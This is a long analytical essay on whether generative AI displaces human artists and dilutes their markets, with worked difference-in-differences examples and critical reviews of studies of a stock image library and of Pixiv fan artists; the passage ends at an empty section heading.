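# Generative AI and human artists: who is displaced, and whether groups can keep making art by human work alone

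## Displacement, dilution and two kinds of artistic value

Generative AI is software that produces pictures, music or text on request, usually from a few words of plain language. Its models have learned statistical patterns from very large collections of existing work, much of it by living artists, and they produce new work at almost no cost. The dispute over it has raised two questions. The first is whether generated output takes income, attention and work away from human artists in the market. The second concerns art that people make together, such as the music at a dance or the drawings that members of a fan community swap. Does that art keep its value when a generated substitute is available, and can a group that wants only human work keep to that rule?

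### What the generators do

In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), its November announcement of a new image model, OpenAI reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its products. At a low quality setting, one version of the model can make a picture in as little as six seconds, and users can revise the result over several rounds while keeping a character or product looking the same. But most of the images made each week probably cost artists no income, because nobody would have paid a person to draw them.

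Music generators produce whole songs, with vocals and instruments. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes the September release from Suno, the music-generation company that Shulman co-founded and runs. The release's three models accept text, audio, images or video as a starting point, and the smallest is open to everyone. Warner Music Group and BMG were among the development partners, so the music business is not united against these generators.

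In an interview published by The Straits Times as *370 books in 20 months* (2026), the South African novelist Coral Hart (a pseudonym) said she started with one paragraph at a time, using two or three prompts for each. She now drafts a whole book in one sequence.

### From assisted to fully generated work

People who argue about "AI art" often have quite different amounts of AI in mind. The French novelist Philippe Jaenada used very little. He won the 2026 Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize. Blick's *Philippe Jaenada assume avoir utilisé l'IA pour «L'Inconnue du quai de Javel»* (2026) reports that he told a radio interviewer the next day that he had used ChatGPT three times for the book: for technical research, to make fun of its absurd answers on a technical point, and for one sentence that it wrote entirely, which he included as a game with the reader. Two days later, RTL's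 *Si tu veux je t'invente un cliché* (2026) described it as half a sentence.

Routine uses go a step further. *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Vu and Laghaei, 2026) found Canadian creative professionals using AI to touch up an illustration, upscale a video or get comments on a draft from a chatbot. All of this is AI-assisted work, in which a person makes the main creative choices and uses a model for part of the task. A musician who tells Suno to have a gospel choir sing the chorus, or to sample the riff at 0:45 and build a beat around it, still makes choices but has handed over more, because the model performs the music.

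Hart hands over even more of the work to AI. She sets the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and her system writes the draft. AI then edits the draft for structure and again for continuity, before a human proofreader removes the telltale signs of AI and does some rewriting. Fully generated work is at the far end of the range. A model produces its content from a prompt, with little human shaping afterwards, as when someone asks Suno for a song with the feel of midnight on a rooftop. Hart's books are hard to place. She makes real choices, but nearly all of them before any text exists, so the books are close to the generated end.

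How much AI use is acceptable in literature is still disputed. In the same season that Jaenada won, the Goncourt jury dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien after accusations of AI use, which his publisher confirmed. Orélien has also acknowledged plagiarism, and the jury may have learned of Jaenada's sentence only after it voted, so the two cases don't establish that literary France tolerates AI use in a sentence but not in a manuscript.

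### Four effects on artists

Displacement is the general term for an artist's loss of income, commissions, audience or position because generated work is available. It happens most directly through substitution, when a buyer takes a generated work in place of a particular human one. For example, a café owner who would have paid an illustrator for a menu cover generates one with AI instead.

Dilution can happen without such a decision. The number of works grows faster than the money or attention that people spend on them, so the average work earns less. The clearest example is a streaming service that splits a fixed sum of subscription money by share of plays. Generated songs now reach some of these services in very large numbers. A singer's payment can shrink even if no listener gives up that singer, because a few extra hours of listening to generated background music reduce the singer's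 share of plays.

Artists may respond by producing less or leaving the market, which economists call crowding out. Two other effects work in the opposite direction. With market expansion, cheap work attracts buyers who would never have paid a human artist's price. With complementarity, artists who use AI tools earn more than they did without them.

All of these can happen at once, which is why a single headline figure tells so little. Take an invented market for small illustrations:

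| | Before generators | After generators |
|---|---|---|
| Human illustrations on offer | 1,000 | 900 |
| Generated illustrations on offer | 0 | 9,100 |
| Sales of human work | 100 at $50 = $5,000 | 70 at $50 = $3,500 |
| Sales of generated work | none | 500 at $5 = $2,500 |
| Total sales | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Average takings per illustration on offer | $5.00 | $0.60 |

Total sales have risen by 20 per cent, while sales of human work have fallen by 30 per cent. If the 30 lost human sales all went to generated pictures, those 30 are substitution and the other 470 generated sales are expansion. The hundred missing human illustrations are crowding out. The last row shows dilution, but the average of sixty cents overstates the harm to human illustrators, whose pictures still bring in $3.89 each on average. Most of the drop comes from thousands of generated pictures that nobody buys.

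If $1,500 of the generated sales goes to illustrators who have taken up the tools, illustrators as a group still earn $5,000, though the money probably isn't going to the same illustrators. A researcher who counts works will correctly report a 30 per cent loss, while one who counts people's incomes will correctly report none.

Hart is an example of complementarity. She has earned more than $1 million so far in 2026 and, by her own estimate, has sold over a million books. Spread over her 371 AI-written titles, $1 million is roughly $2,700 a title, so her income depends on publishing many books. Her earnings cannot show whether she found new readers or took them from other romance novelists, which is what matters most to those novelists.

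Predictions that AI will assist artists more than it replaces them deserve some suspicion. Vu and Laghaei, who work at the Dais, a Toronto think tank, sorted Canadian occupations by exposure (how likely a worker is to meet AI on the job) and complementarity (whether AI is more likely to assist with the tasks than to replace them). They conclude that creative occupations have relatively high complementarity, but their figures barely support this. About 42 per cent of creative-sector workers are in high-complementarity occupations, compared with 41 per cent of the whole workforce. Among highly exposed workers, for whom complementarity matters most, the creative sector's share is lower, at about 41 per cent compared with 48. Complementarity is also a measure of tasks and does not show what workers earn.

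Vu and Laghaei are more convincing on buyers. They ranked tasks by how much harm an error would do and compared that with actual use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Designing page layouts is at the 24th percentile for the consequence of errors and the 89th for use of Claude, while gathering information for news stories is at the 63rd and the 26th. The pattern is loose, since reviewing art and design materials has the lowest error consequence of their five examples but is only at the 39th percentile for Claude use. Still, it is plausible that a client may settle for "good enough" and skip the freelancer when a flaw would do little harm. Generated work therefore doesn't have to be as good as human work to replace it. Substitution also starts mostly with people outside the arts, who tend to generate a piece from scratch, whereas a professional would use the tool for a small part of the job.

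### Difference-in-differences

To measure displacement, a researcher has to know what artists would have earned had the generators never arrived. Nobody can observe that. The usual workaround is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change over the same period in a similar, less exposed group. Four numbers are enough to show the method, here the average commissions per artist in a year, again invented:

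| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrators (exposed) | 20 | 17 |
| Mural painters (less exposed) | 10 | 11 |

Illustrators lost 3 commissions each. Mural painters gained 1, which suggests that demand for art was growing. If illustrators would have gained 1 as well, the generators cost them not 3 commissions but 4:

(17 − 20) − (11 − 10) = −4

This estimate depends on what economists call the parallel trends assumption, that without the generators both groups' commissions would have changed alike. "Alike" could mean by the same number or by the same percentage. Mural painters' commissions grew by 10 per cent, and the same growth rate would have taken illustrators from 20 to 22, which makes the loss 5. We can't tell from the four numbers alone which reading is right. Data from earlier years can help, because they show whether the two groups' commissions used to change alike, and whether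 they did so in number or in percentage.

A comparison group can produce a wrong estimate for several reasons. If mural painters had long been gaining a commission a year while illustrators' commissions stayed flat, the true loss is 3, not 4. A city may also have launched a mural grant in the month the generator came out, which would inflate the estimate. The most awkward problem is leakage, where illustrators who lose clients take up mural painting and compete for the same commissions. This may keep the mural painters' average at 10 when it would otherwise have risen to 11. The estimated harm then falls from 4 to 3, even though the harm has spread to a second trade.

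Real studies try to limit these problems through the events and groups they choose. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, by Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), compares a Chinese platform for outsourced art before and after an image generator was leaked. Artists and clients have little chance to adjust before a leak, so the earlier figures give a clean baseline. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, by Christos Makridis, compares more exposed with less exposed artistic occupations in the United States from 2017 to 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release. Comparing artists with other artists makes sense because a recession or a pandemic affects both groups. The weak point may be the exposure index, which measures exposure to language models. An illustrator who competes with image generators could be classed as less exposed,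 which would pull the estimate towards zero.

### Product value and process value

The product value of a picture or a song is its worth as something to be seen, heard or used, whoever made it. A stock photograph on an insurance leaflet has little other value. Process value is the worth of making a work, or of making it with others, apart from the quality of the result. Singing in an amateur choir has a lot of process value, and people still do it even though recordings of much better choirs are available.

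Some buyers also care who made a work, even when they could not tell it from another by looking. This interest in the process can support a price only if buyers have provenance, meaning evidence of who made the work and how. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences value human-made work, credible provenance matters for income as well as for taste.

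This point is a problem for Hart's defence of her books, which is that they sell. She mentions AI only where a sales platform requires it, so many of her buyers presumably do not know that it was used. Sales to such readers are good evidence of product value, but no evidence that readers are indifferent to authorship. Hart also asks, about Orélien's novel, whether somebody who needs an AI label in order to hate a book really hates the book or hates AI. Quite possibly such a reader hates AI. Similarly, few people think a collector confused if he stops liking a painting on learning that the signature is forged, even though he has not changed his mind about the brushwork.

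Artists can similarly lose their livelihood without losing their practice. An illustrator whose clients have all left can still draw in the evenings, and may even draw better things. The reverse also happens, when artists still earn an income from art but stop making it. Vu and Laghaei cite research by the Institute for the Future of Work in which some creative workers reported that clients had hired them to oversee and evaluate generated content instead of making their own.

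The two losses are connected, mainly through training over time. Beginners learn on small, low-stakes commissions, so a trade that loses this work may later run short of skilled people, including those who teach amateurs. This link needs its own evidence. If illustrators' incomes fell by half, that alone would not show that people get less out of drawing together, and a well-attended amateur drawing circle would not replace the lost income.

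The remedies also differ. Income depends on thousands of strangers who have agreed to nothing and will mostly buy what suits them. Process value is found largely within groups, and groups can make decisions. The contra dance musician Jeff Kaufman makes roughly this argument for choosing human work. A group can decide to adopt a human-only norm, a shared rule that its works, or a stated part of them, are made by people without generative AI. The norm is easy to declare but harder to keep when a member can break it in six seconds and nobody can tell from the result.

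Ten cases bear on the two questions. Five concern markets and pay: a stock image library, the Japanese fan-art site Pixiv, self-published novels on Amazon, statistics on artists' jobs, and music streaming. For the image trade, *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) addresses the problem of the invented market, described above, with data from a real marketplace for creative goods. A sixth case, experiments on human authorship, tests whether audiences care who made a work. The seventh is contra dancing, a social folk dance whose community kept live musicians long after recordings could have replaced them. The other three concern enforcement, and their rules rest on different kinds of power: the music shop Bandcamp can take a record down, Chinese commission circles can make an artist draw live in front of witnesses, and a union can hold an employer to a contract.

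## A stock image library that let AI pictures in

A stock image library licenses ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. A journalist writing about petrol prices, for example, might need a photo of a woman filling up her car. In December 2022 one of the largest libraries announced that artists could sell pictures they had made with generative AI, as long as they labelled them. The library kept these pictures out of some of its markets, which gave Samuel Goldberg of Stanford and Tai Lam of UCLA a comparison group.

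Goldberg (2026) presented the latest estimates in a May talk, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*. In the markets that AI pictures could enter, the number of new pictures rose by 136 per cent, the number of active artists by 47 per cent and total sales by 82 per cent. But over the same period, the output of non-AI pictures fell by 15 per cent, the number of artists making them by 29 per cent and their sales by 28 per cent.

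### One price for every picture

Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, and every picture costs the same. The artist receives 33 per cent of the net price, which on a $30 plan for ten pictures comes to about $1 a picture. The library kept this system when AI pictures arrived. A seller of AI pictures therefore can't undercut an illustrator, and she can't lower her price or charge more for work done by hand. She loses income only when buyers pick other pictures or never come across hers.

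AI pictures could not enter the "editorial" markets, which are for news and for pictures of real brands. Goldberg and Lam collected about 3.3 million pictures by 62,000 artists under 1,841 search keywords, and treated each keyword as a small market. The 395 keywords that name brands, such as Starbucks or Chanel, are the comparison group, and the rest, such as "tennis ball", are the group exposed to AI pictures.

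Before the change, output and sales in the two groups moved roughly in parallel, but at very different levels. In the brand markets, 82 per cent of new pictures sold, compared with only 24 per cent in the others. With a gap that large, comparing percentages rather than plain numbers could change the result, but here the direction is the same either way. In plain numbers, non-AI sales fell by about 3.5 pictures per keyword per month, from about 8.

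Leakage is a bigger worry. A photographer who stops photographing tennis balls may switch to Starbucks cups, which raises output in the comparison group and makes the fall in the exposed group look larger than it was. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with weights meant to favour brand markets whose pictures looked least like those in the exposed market. The estimated fall in non-AI output shrank from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent. So some leakage is plausible, but it probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

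### Search and congestion

Goldberg and Lam's model explains how sales can rise in total while each artist sells less. Potential artists decide whether to offer a picture and whether to make it with AI. Potential buyers decide whether to search at all, and they are keener when the average picture is likely to suit them and when the library is large. To keep things simple, a buyer who searches looks at one picture at random and buys it if it suits. If *r* is the average chance that a picture suits, *M* the share of potential artists who take part, and *β* the strength of buyers' taste for a large library, then:

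share of buyers who search = *r* + *βM*

Goldberg and Lam's simulation has 4,500 potential buyers, 5,000 potential artists, a *β* of 1 and a one-in-four chance that a non-AI picture suits a buyer. If 1,000 artists take part, all without AI, *M* is 0.2 and 45 per cent of buyers search. A quarter of those 2,025 people buy, making 506 sales.

Now 1,000 sellers of AI pictures join, and their pictures are exactly as appealing as the original artists' and no cheaper. The larger library draws in 65 per cent of buyers, and total sales rise to 731. But buyers' searches are now spread over twice as many pictures, so the original artists make only 366 sales, a loss of more than a quarter. This loss is called the congestion effect. Artists who were only just covering their costs will then leave, which is called crowding out.

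The outcome depends on how good the AI pictures are. If only one in twenty AI pictures suits a buyer, fewer buyers search and total sales drop to 371. If AI pictures are far better than the rest, they can attract so many buyers that even the remaining non-AI artists sell more, although most of the others have probably left by then.

The real library is between these extremes. Total sales and measured quality went up, which rules out the shrinking market, but the chance that any given picture sold went down. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes a similar dilution among books. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, offer a gloomier model, in which generated content pollutes the information that buyers rely on. In Goldberg and Lam's model, by contrast, buyers like a bigger library for its own sake, and their explanation of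 why sales grew relies heavily on this assumption.

### How firm the estimates are

The fullest account of the study is still the working paper of May 2025, and its estimates differ from Goldberg's later ones:

| Change in markets open to AI pictures | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| New non-AI pictures | −20% | −15% |
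| Non-AI artists | −22% | −29% |
| Non-AI sales | −32% | −28% |

The introduction to the 2025 paper reports rises of 78 per cent in new pictures and 39 per cent in total sales, and Waikar (2025) repeated both figures in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. These figures are logarithmic coefficients written as percentages, which substantially understates large rises. The coefficient for new pictures, 0.786, means that output was multiplied by e^0.786, or about 2.19, a rise of 119 per cent.

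All six changes go in the same direction in both versions. The growth in total sales is the least certain, because Goldberg and Lam knew only whether a picture had ever sold, not when or how often. They assumed that each sale happened in the picture's first month. When they spread the sales over later months, the 2025 estimate of that growth fell from 48 per cent to 13, while the estimated loss of non-AI sales changed only from 32 per cent to 34.

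The labels could also be wrong, since a seller might hide their use of AI to reach buyers who filter AI pictures out. The uniform price gives sellers little other reason to lie, and the library suspends those who do and removes all their pictures. In *Adobe Stock is no longer fit for professional use*, a thread on Adobe's user forum, one customer complains that at least three of ten downloads turned out to be AI. If such mislabelling was common in the study's markets, some sales counted as "non-AI" were AI sales and the true loss was larger.

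### Seventy-two sales out of 182

Suppose non-AI artists made all 100 sales before the change. Under the 2026 estimates, they now make 72 sales and sellers of AI pictures make 110, for a total of 182. The non-AI share has fallen from 100 per cent to about 40 per cent. If each of the 28 lost sales went to an AI picture, then 28 of the 110 AI sales replaced non-AI sales and the other 82 expanded the market.

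The same calculation for output gives 236 new pictures, 85 of them non-AI. Seventy-two sales from those 85 pictures is 15 per cent fewer sales per picture than before. Goldberg says the non-AI sales rate fell by 5 per cent, but he probably means percentage points, since the 2025 paper reports a fall of 5.6 points. In these markets 24 per cent of new pictures used to sell, so a fall of 5 points would cut the sales rate by about 21 per cent, somewhat more than the 15 per cent calculated here.

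These sums are rough because each estimate is an average over many small markets, and such averages may not be consistent with each other. For instance, the 2025 estimates imply that 37 per cent of new pictures were non-AI, whereas Goldberg and Lam's direct count gives 64 per cent. The count seems to include the months before AI pictures arrived, which may explain part of the gap.

The 2026 figures also suggest that the non-AI artists who left bore the whole loss of income. For every 100 of these artists and 100 sales before, there are now 71 artists and 72 sales, so sales per artist have hardly changed. Those who stayed each upload about 20 per cent more pictures to earn the same money. The 2025 figures suggest that those who stayed lost income too, with 78 artists sharing 68 sales, a drop of about 12 per cent each.

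But neither calculation tracks individual artists. Suppose the 71 who stayed were the better sellers and used to make 85 of the 100 sales. Their sales would then have fallen from 85 to 72, nearly half of the total loss, even though the average per artist looks the same as before. An illustrator who takes up AI also counts as having left the non-AI group, but may be earning more than ever. The AI label covers pictures made partly with AI as well as fully generated ones.

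Goldberg and Lam think that mostly weaker artists left, but their data suggest that some substantial ones did too. They calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all sellers' percentage shares of a market, so that ten equal sellers score 1,000 and a monopolist scores 10,000. Among non-AI sellers, the index rose by 539 points, compared with an average of about 1,400. Very small sellers add almost nothing to the index, so their departure alone would hardly have moved it. Settling the question requires following the same people over time, as Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) do for illustrators on Pixiv in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*.

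Some artists stopped contributing before they faced competition from AI images. According to Goldberg and Lam, the library put its policy into effect six months after announcing it, and in those six months non-AI output fell by 14 per cent and the number of non-AI artists by 16 per cent. Perhaps they were discouraged or angry. However, if the unnamed library is Adobe Stock, the timing is less clear. *Announcing the Adobe Stock policy on generative AI content* (MatHayward, 2022) described a very similar policy on 5 December 2022, and by then Adobe had already begun to accept AI illustrations.

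### Quality, variety and subject matter

Goldberg and Lam measured quality by what buyers had wanted in the past. They trained a model on pictures from before the policy to predict whether a picture would sell, then used it to score later ones. Given one picture that sold and one that didn't, the model gives the sold picture the higher score about 72 per cent of the time, so its scores are useful but crude. In Goldberg's 2026 figures, quality rose by 10 per cent overall and by 2 per cent for non-AI pictures, which fits with weaker artists leaving. The 2025 paper found no detectable improvement in the non-AI pictures that people actually bought. Goldberg and Lam suspect that the large number of AI pictures made the good non-AI ones harder to find.

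The two versions differ on variety. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam reported that variety rose overall because AI pictures explored subjects and styles the library had lacked, though they clustered together there. The 2026 abstract stresses that AI pictures cluster so closely that their value to the market may be limited, while non-AI artists spread out into niches.

The effects also varied by type of market. These percentages come from the 2025 coefficients, with small and large markets divided at the median of 374 pictures:

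| Type of market | All new pictures | New non-AI pictures | Non-AI sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +163% | −13% | −23% |
| Large | +85% | −25% | −38% |
| Mostly pictures of people | +145% | −17% | −32% |
| Mostly other subjects | +87% | −23% | −31% |

These figures only partly support Goldberg and Lam's warning that niche markets are particularly at risk. AI pictures entered small markets in large numbers, probably because high production costs had kept those markets small, but non-AI artists lost proportionally more sales in large markets. The chance that a given non-AI picture would sell fell more in small markets, by 7 percentage points compared with 4 in large ones, because artists in small markets cut their output less than buyers cut their purchases.

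Pictures of people need a release, a signed permission from the person shown. This is a problem for AI pictures, because an invented face may resemble somebody real. Goldberg and Lam suggest that releases help photographers set their work apart, so that AI and non-AI pictures can coexist. Non-AI output held up slightly better in markets for pictures of people, but sales fell by about a third whether or not the pictures showed people, so releases do not seem to have protected sales.

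### The case against a ban

Goldberg and Lam conclude that their findings don't support banning AI pictures. Buyers get more variety and better quality, so they buy more. The sellers who leave are mostly the weaker ones, as normally happens with competition. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar. A ban would also take away the income of the new sellers, some of whom used to work without AI. Goldberg and Lam favour labelling and fair access to the tools, and they see a case for paying the artists whose work trained the models. The Marketing Science Institute's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?* points out that copyright payments would also make AI pictures more expensive to produce and so slow the crowding out.

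Buyers' gains don't go to the illustrators who lost income. At $1 a picture, non-AI artists who together earned $100 now earn $72. The library keeps roughly $2 for every $1 it pays out, so if the extra sales came from new subscriptions, its share rose from $200 to $364. That increase would be almost six times the $28 the artists lost, but nothing obliges the library to compensate them. Economists often call a change efficient when the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. Goldberg and Lam don't fully calculate the gains and losses, so it remains unproven that this change was efficient even in that sense. They also worry that a long decline in original pictures would leave less new material for everyone, and for training future models.

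Some evidence suggests that bans keep artists active. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* summarises research by Huang, Fu and Ghose on two visual arts platforms. Creators became less active on the one that launched an AI image generator and more active on the one that prohibited AI art. But more active artists don't necessarily earn more, and a library that bans AI uploads can't stop its customers from generating pictures themselves.

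Goldberg and Lam thought customers were unlikely to do this, because they come to a library for reliable sourcing and clear rights. That looks doubtful now. Adobe executive David Wadhwani said on the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that its traditional stock business had declined faster than expected, and spoke of giving customers a choice between stock and generative AI. iStock, by contrast, promises a library made entirely by humans, though Juniper (2026), in *“Always AI-free” says iStock*, found that it urges customers to alter the pictures with AI. iStock's owner, Getty Images, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Stout, in *Getty Images Chapter 11*, attributes this mainly to debt and legal bills, with AI also reducing its margins, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence against human-only libraries.

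### Art bought for its maker

The 2025 paper tracks the markets for only 18 months after the announcement, when sellers were advising one another to check their AI pictures for flaws at 200 or 300 per cent zoom. By May 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), Adobe's library had taken in over 300 million AI images in three years, as many as the real photos that photographers had uploaded in 20 years. Better generators may well have increased both the buyers' gains and the artists' losses since then, and they make it easier to do without a library.

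Newer data from the same market would still leave out buyers who want work by a particular artist. Almost all stock pictures are for commercial use, and customers prefer one that nobody else has used because it helps their page in search results. They are paying for product value. Some, such as news editors who must tell readers when a picture is AI, want to know that it is a genuine photograph, but they rarely mind who took it. Every picture also costs the same, so a customer who admired a particular photographer could not pay her more. A 28 per cent fall in stock sales is therefore no reason to think that someone who commissions a portrait of her dog from a painter she has followed for years would accept a generated one.

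## Fan artists on Pixiv after an anime image generator appeared

Pixiv is a Japanese website for anime and manga-style art, with more than 100 million registered users. Its visitors look at pictures for free, unlike customers of a stock library, and many care about the artist as well as the picture. Nearly three-quarters of the illustrations are fan art, which shows characters from an existing franchise such as Pokémon. Kim and colleagues studied about 10 million posts to find out whether an image generator made the site's human artists post less.

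Artists on Pixiv post free pictures, and viewers bookmark the ones they like. Some of those viewers later pay a monthly subscription for extra pictures, through Pixiv's Fanbox service or an outside one such as Patreon. Others pay for requested drawings or buy printed books. Kim and colleagues call illustrators "commercial" if at least half their posts link to a place to pay, and only 2.3 per cent of established illustrators meet that definition. For most of the others, bookmarks and friendly comments are probably the main reward. Pixiv itself earns money from adverts, premium memberships and a 10 per cent commission on subscriptions and requests, so it can gain from AI pictures that bring in visitors even if those pictures harm human artists.

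### Why comic artists are the comparison group

On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan launched NovelAI's image generator, which specialised in anime pictures and cost as little as $10 a month. Three days later hackers leaked the model, and according to Zhang and colleagues, people could then run it on their own computers for free. Kim and colleagues count uploads by month, so their estimates cover the launch and the leak together.

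By November about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 per cent of new comics. A comic needs its characters to look the same from panel to panel, and the 2022 generator couldn't do this. When Kim and colleagues asked it twice for the same character in a business suit playing a guitar, the two pictures had different guitar straps and shirt buttons. They could not appear in the same comic, though either would work as an illustration. Kim and colleagues therefore use comic artists as the less exposed group in a difference-in-differences comparison.

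The sample consists of about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of them adopted AI, meaning that it generated more than half of their later posts. This count leaves out anyone who generated a rough sketch and then painted over it. Newcomers posted nearly 90 per cent of the AI pictures. About 23,000 new illustrators relied mainly on AI, and they averaged 15 posts a month, roughly ten times as many as an established illustrator. But more than 80 per cent of the new illustrators did not rely on it.

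### Who posted less

After the launch, established illustrators uploaded 10.1 per cent fewer posts than expected from the comparison with comic artists. The estimate accounts for each artist's usual rate of posting and each franchise's popularity in each month, so a new Pokémon game shouldn't distort it. The average illustrator posted about 1.6 times a month, so the loss is roughly one post every six months.

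The true loss may be larger than 10.1 per cent, because Kim and colleagues follow each artist only from their first post to their last. An illustrator who quit in October 2022 drops out of the data instead of being counted as posting nothing afterwards. If the generator made more illustrators than comic artists quit, the estimate leaves out that part of the crowding out, which was large in the stock image library.

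Commercial illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3 per cent and other illustrators' by 9.4 per cent. This looks like evidence that artists with money at stake retreated furthest, but each figure is relative to comic artists of the same kind. Kim and colleagues' coefficients also allow a comparison of all four groups with one baseline, the non-commercial comic artists:

| Change in uploads relative to the baseline | Non-commercial | Commercial |
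|---|---|---|
| Comic artists | 0 (baseline) | +12% |
| Illustrators | −9% | −4% |

Commercial illustrators' posting held up better than other illustrators'. Their loss looks large because they are compared with commercial comic artists, who were posting much more. Without the generator, illustrators might have had the same increase. But comic artists often post samples to advertise books at fairs, and Kim and colleagues suggest that a big fair in August 2022 disturbed their data. If fairs were recovering after the pandemic, the increase in comic artists' posts may have had little to do with AI.

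The most productive 1 per cent of illustrators, who had averaged more than 12 posts a month, cut their uploads by about 15 per cent. The rest of the top half cut theirs by 7 to 10 per cent, while the bottom half posted about 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. Another possible explanation is that the data exclude artists who quit, which would raise the average if the least active were the ones who left.

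Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found a bigger fall on the art site DeviantArt. After the site introduced an image generator, digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works than craft artists. Lin sampled artists whose work the site had featured, and Kim and colleagues argue that studies of such prominent artists overstate the average effect. That is plausible, although Kim and colleagues sorted their own artists by number of uploads, not popularity. DeviantArt had also begun to include members' art in training data by default, which gave artists a separate reason to stop posting.

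### Fewer bookmarks

Kim and colleagues think illustrators posted less partly because each picture attracted less attention. They know the date of every bookmark, so they can count each post's new bookmarks by month. After the launch, bookmarks per illustration fell by about 28 to 32 per cent relative to comics.

Dilution alone would produce a fall of this kind. If viewers gave out a fixed number of bookmarks and liked AI pictures as much as human ones, human illustrations would keep 78 per cent of the bookmarks, because 22 in every 100 illustrations are AI pictures. Human comics would keep 96 per cent of theirs, so human illustrations would lose about 19 per cent relative to comics. The assumption of equal appeal is roughly right, since in their first few months AI illustrations received an average of 63 bookmarks a month and human ones 75.

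The measured loss is larger, possibly because it mostly concerns older pictures. The method compares each post before and after the launch, and a picture posted in December, after the launch, has no earlier data for comparison. New AI pictures may have hurt older pictures more than new human work by pushing the older ones down the search results.

In a second test, Kim and colleagues compared franchises by the ratio of newcomers' monthly AI illustrations after the launch to all monthly illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact* and close to zero for *Detective Conan*. They suggest that franchises differ in how much training material exists and how strictly the owners enforce copyright.

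Illustrations lost more bookmarks in franchises with more AI pictures, and the relationship is very clear. On the fitted line, a franchise with one AI picture for every two earlier illustrations lost about 45 per cent of its bookmarks per post, compared with a franchise that had none. Its artists' uploads fell by about 7 per cent on the same comparison, but the evidence for this effect is weak (p = 0.075).

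So direct competition explains the loss of attention much better than the loss of uploads. Artists may respond slowly to a shrinking audience, or much of the fall in uploads may come from fear or anger, which could affect *Detective Conan* artists as much as anyone. Such feelings seem to have been enough to reduce posting on Lofter, the Chinese platform in Huang, Fu and Ghose's research that launched an image generator in March 2023. According to *Online Appendix A Platform AI Policies*, Lofter withdrew the tool after two days. The tool could no longer compete with artists, yet they were still posting less six months later. Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026) puts the drop at more than 15 per cent.

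### Changing tags and franchises

Artists on Pixiv label their posts with tags such as "black hair" or "school uniform", which viewers use to search. Kim and colleagues identified the 15 per cent of illustrators whose earlier tags were most popular with AI users. Before the image generator launched, about 20 per cent of these illustrators' tags were among those that AI pictures took over most heavily. After the launch, that share fell by about 2 percentage points, while it rose slightly among other illustrators. They interpret this as the first group avoiding tags crowded with AI pictures.

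They also found signs of diversification among illustrators who had worked mainly on the franchises with the most AI pictures. These illustrators began to cover more franchises, by about 0.06 a month relative to the others, which is equivalent to one artist in 17 adding a franchise. An artist who draws both Pokémon and *Naruto* characters is safer if AI pictures flood only one of the two.

Both results could partly be regression to the mean. Kim and colleagues selected the exposed artists based on what they had posted before the launch. Someone who drew an unusual number of black-haired schoolgirls in that period would probably have drawn fewer later anyway, and someone who had stuck to one franchise would probably have tried another. Because the selection used posts right up to the launch, this drift would begin when the generator appeared. Repeating the analysis as if the launch had happened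 a year earlier would show how much of the change is real. Some of the change could also be in tagging alone, since an artist can drop a tag without changing the picture.

### Doubts about the comparison

Comic artists were also partly exposed to AI. Four per cent of comics were AI-generated, and for about a fifth of comic artists, illustrations made up more than 40 per cent of posts. If comic artists lost out too, the comparison understates the harm. For example, if uploads fall in proportion to the share of AI posts, a gap of 18 percentage points produced the 10.1 per cent fall, and the full 22 points would produce about 12 per cent. Viewers tired of AI illustrations may also have turned to comics, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the loss of bookmarks.

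Pixiv illustrators may have posted some of the missing pictures elsewhere, such as on Twitter, or kept them for paying subscribers. In Lin's DeviantArt sample, 77 per cent of artists also used other platforms, and *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* found that such artists cut back more on Lofter. Kim and colleagues can't observe pictures shared in these ways, so the drop they found in public posts on Pixiv doesn't necessarily mean that artists made less art.

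The Pixiv data also don't show what artists earned. Zhang and colleagues studied a Chinese commission platform and report that, after the same leak, prices for anime character portraits fell by 64 per cent, orders rose by 121 per cent and total revenue rose by 56 per cent. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because those changes in price and orders would have cut revenue by about 20 per cent. The figures are consistent if they are logarithmic coefficients misreported as percentages, the same mistake as in Goldberg and Lam's introduction. In that case, prices fell by about 47 per cent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 per cent.

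Artists who had joined before the leak won 97 per cent of the later orders, so newcomers did not take over the market. But some of those artists presumably used the leaked model themselves. Similar suspicions have led some Chinese commission circles to demand live drawing tests. The growth came mainly from cheap personal orders, so an artist who still drew everything by hand may have faced halved prices without being able to take on three times the work. Revenue on a commission site can therefore rise while artists like those on Pixiv suffer losses.

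The data end in March 2023, six months after the launch. OpenAI's latest image model can keep a character looking the same across several pictures, which removes much of the protection that comics had. If the study were repeated today, illustrators and comic artists might be harmed equally, and comparing them would then show no harm. A new study would need a different comparison group.

### Separate pages for human and AI work

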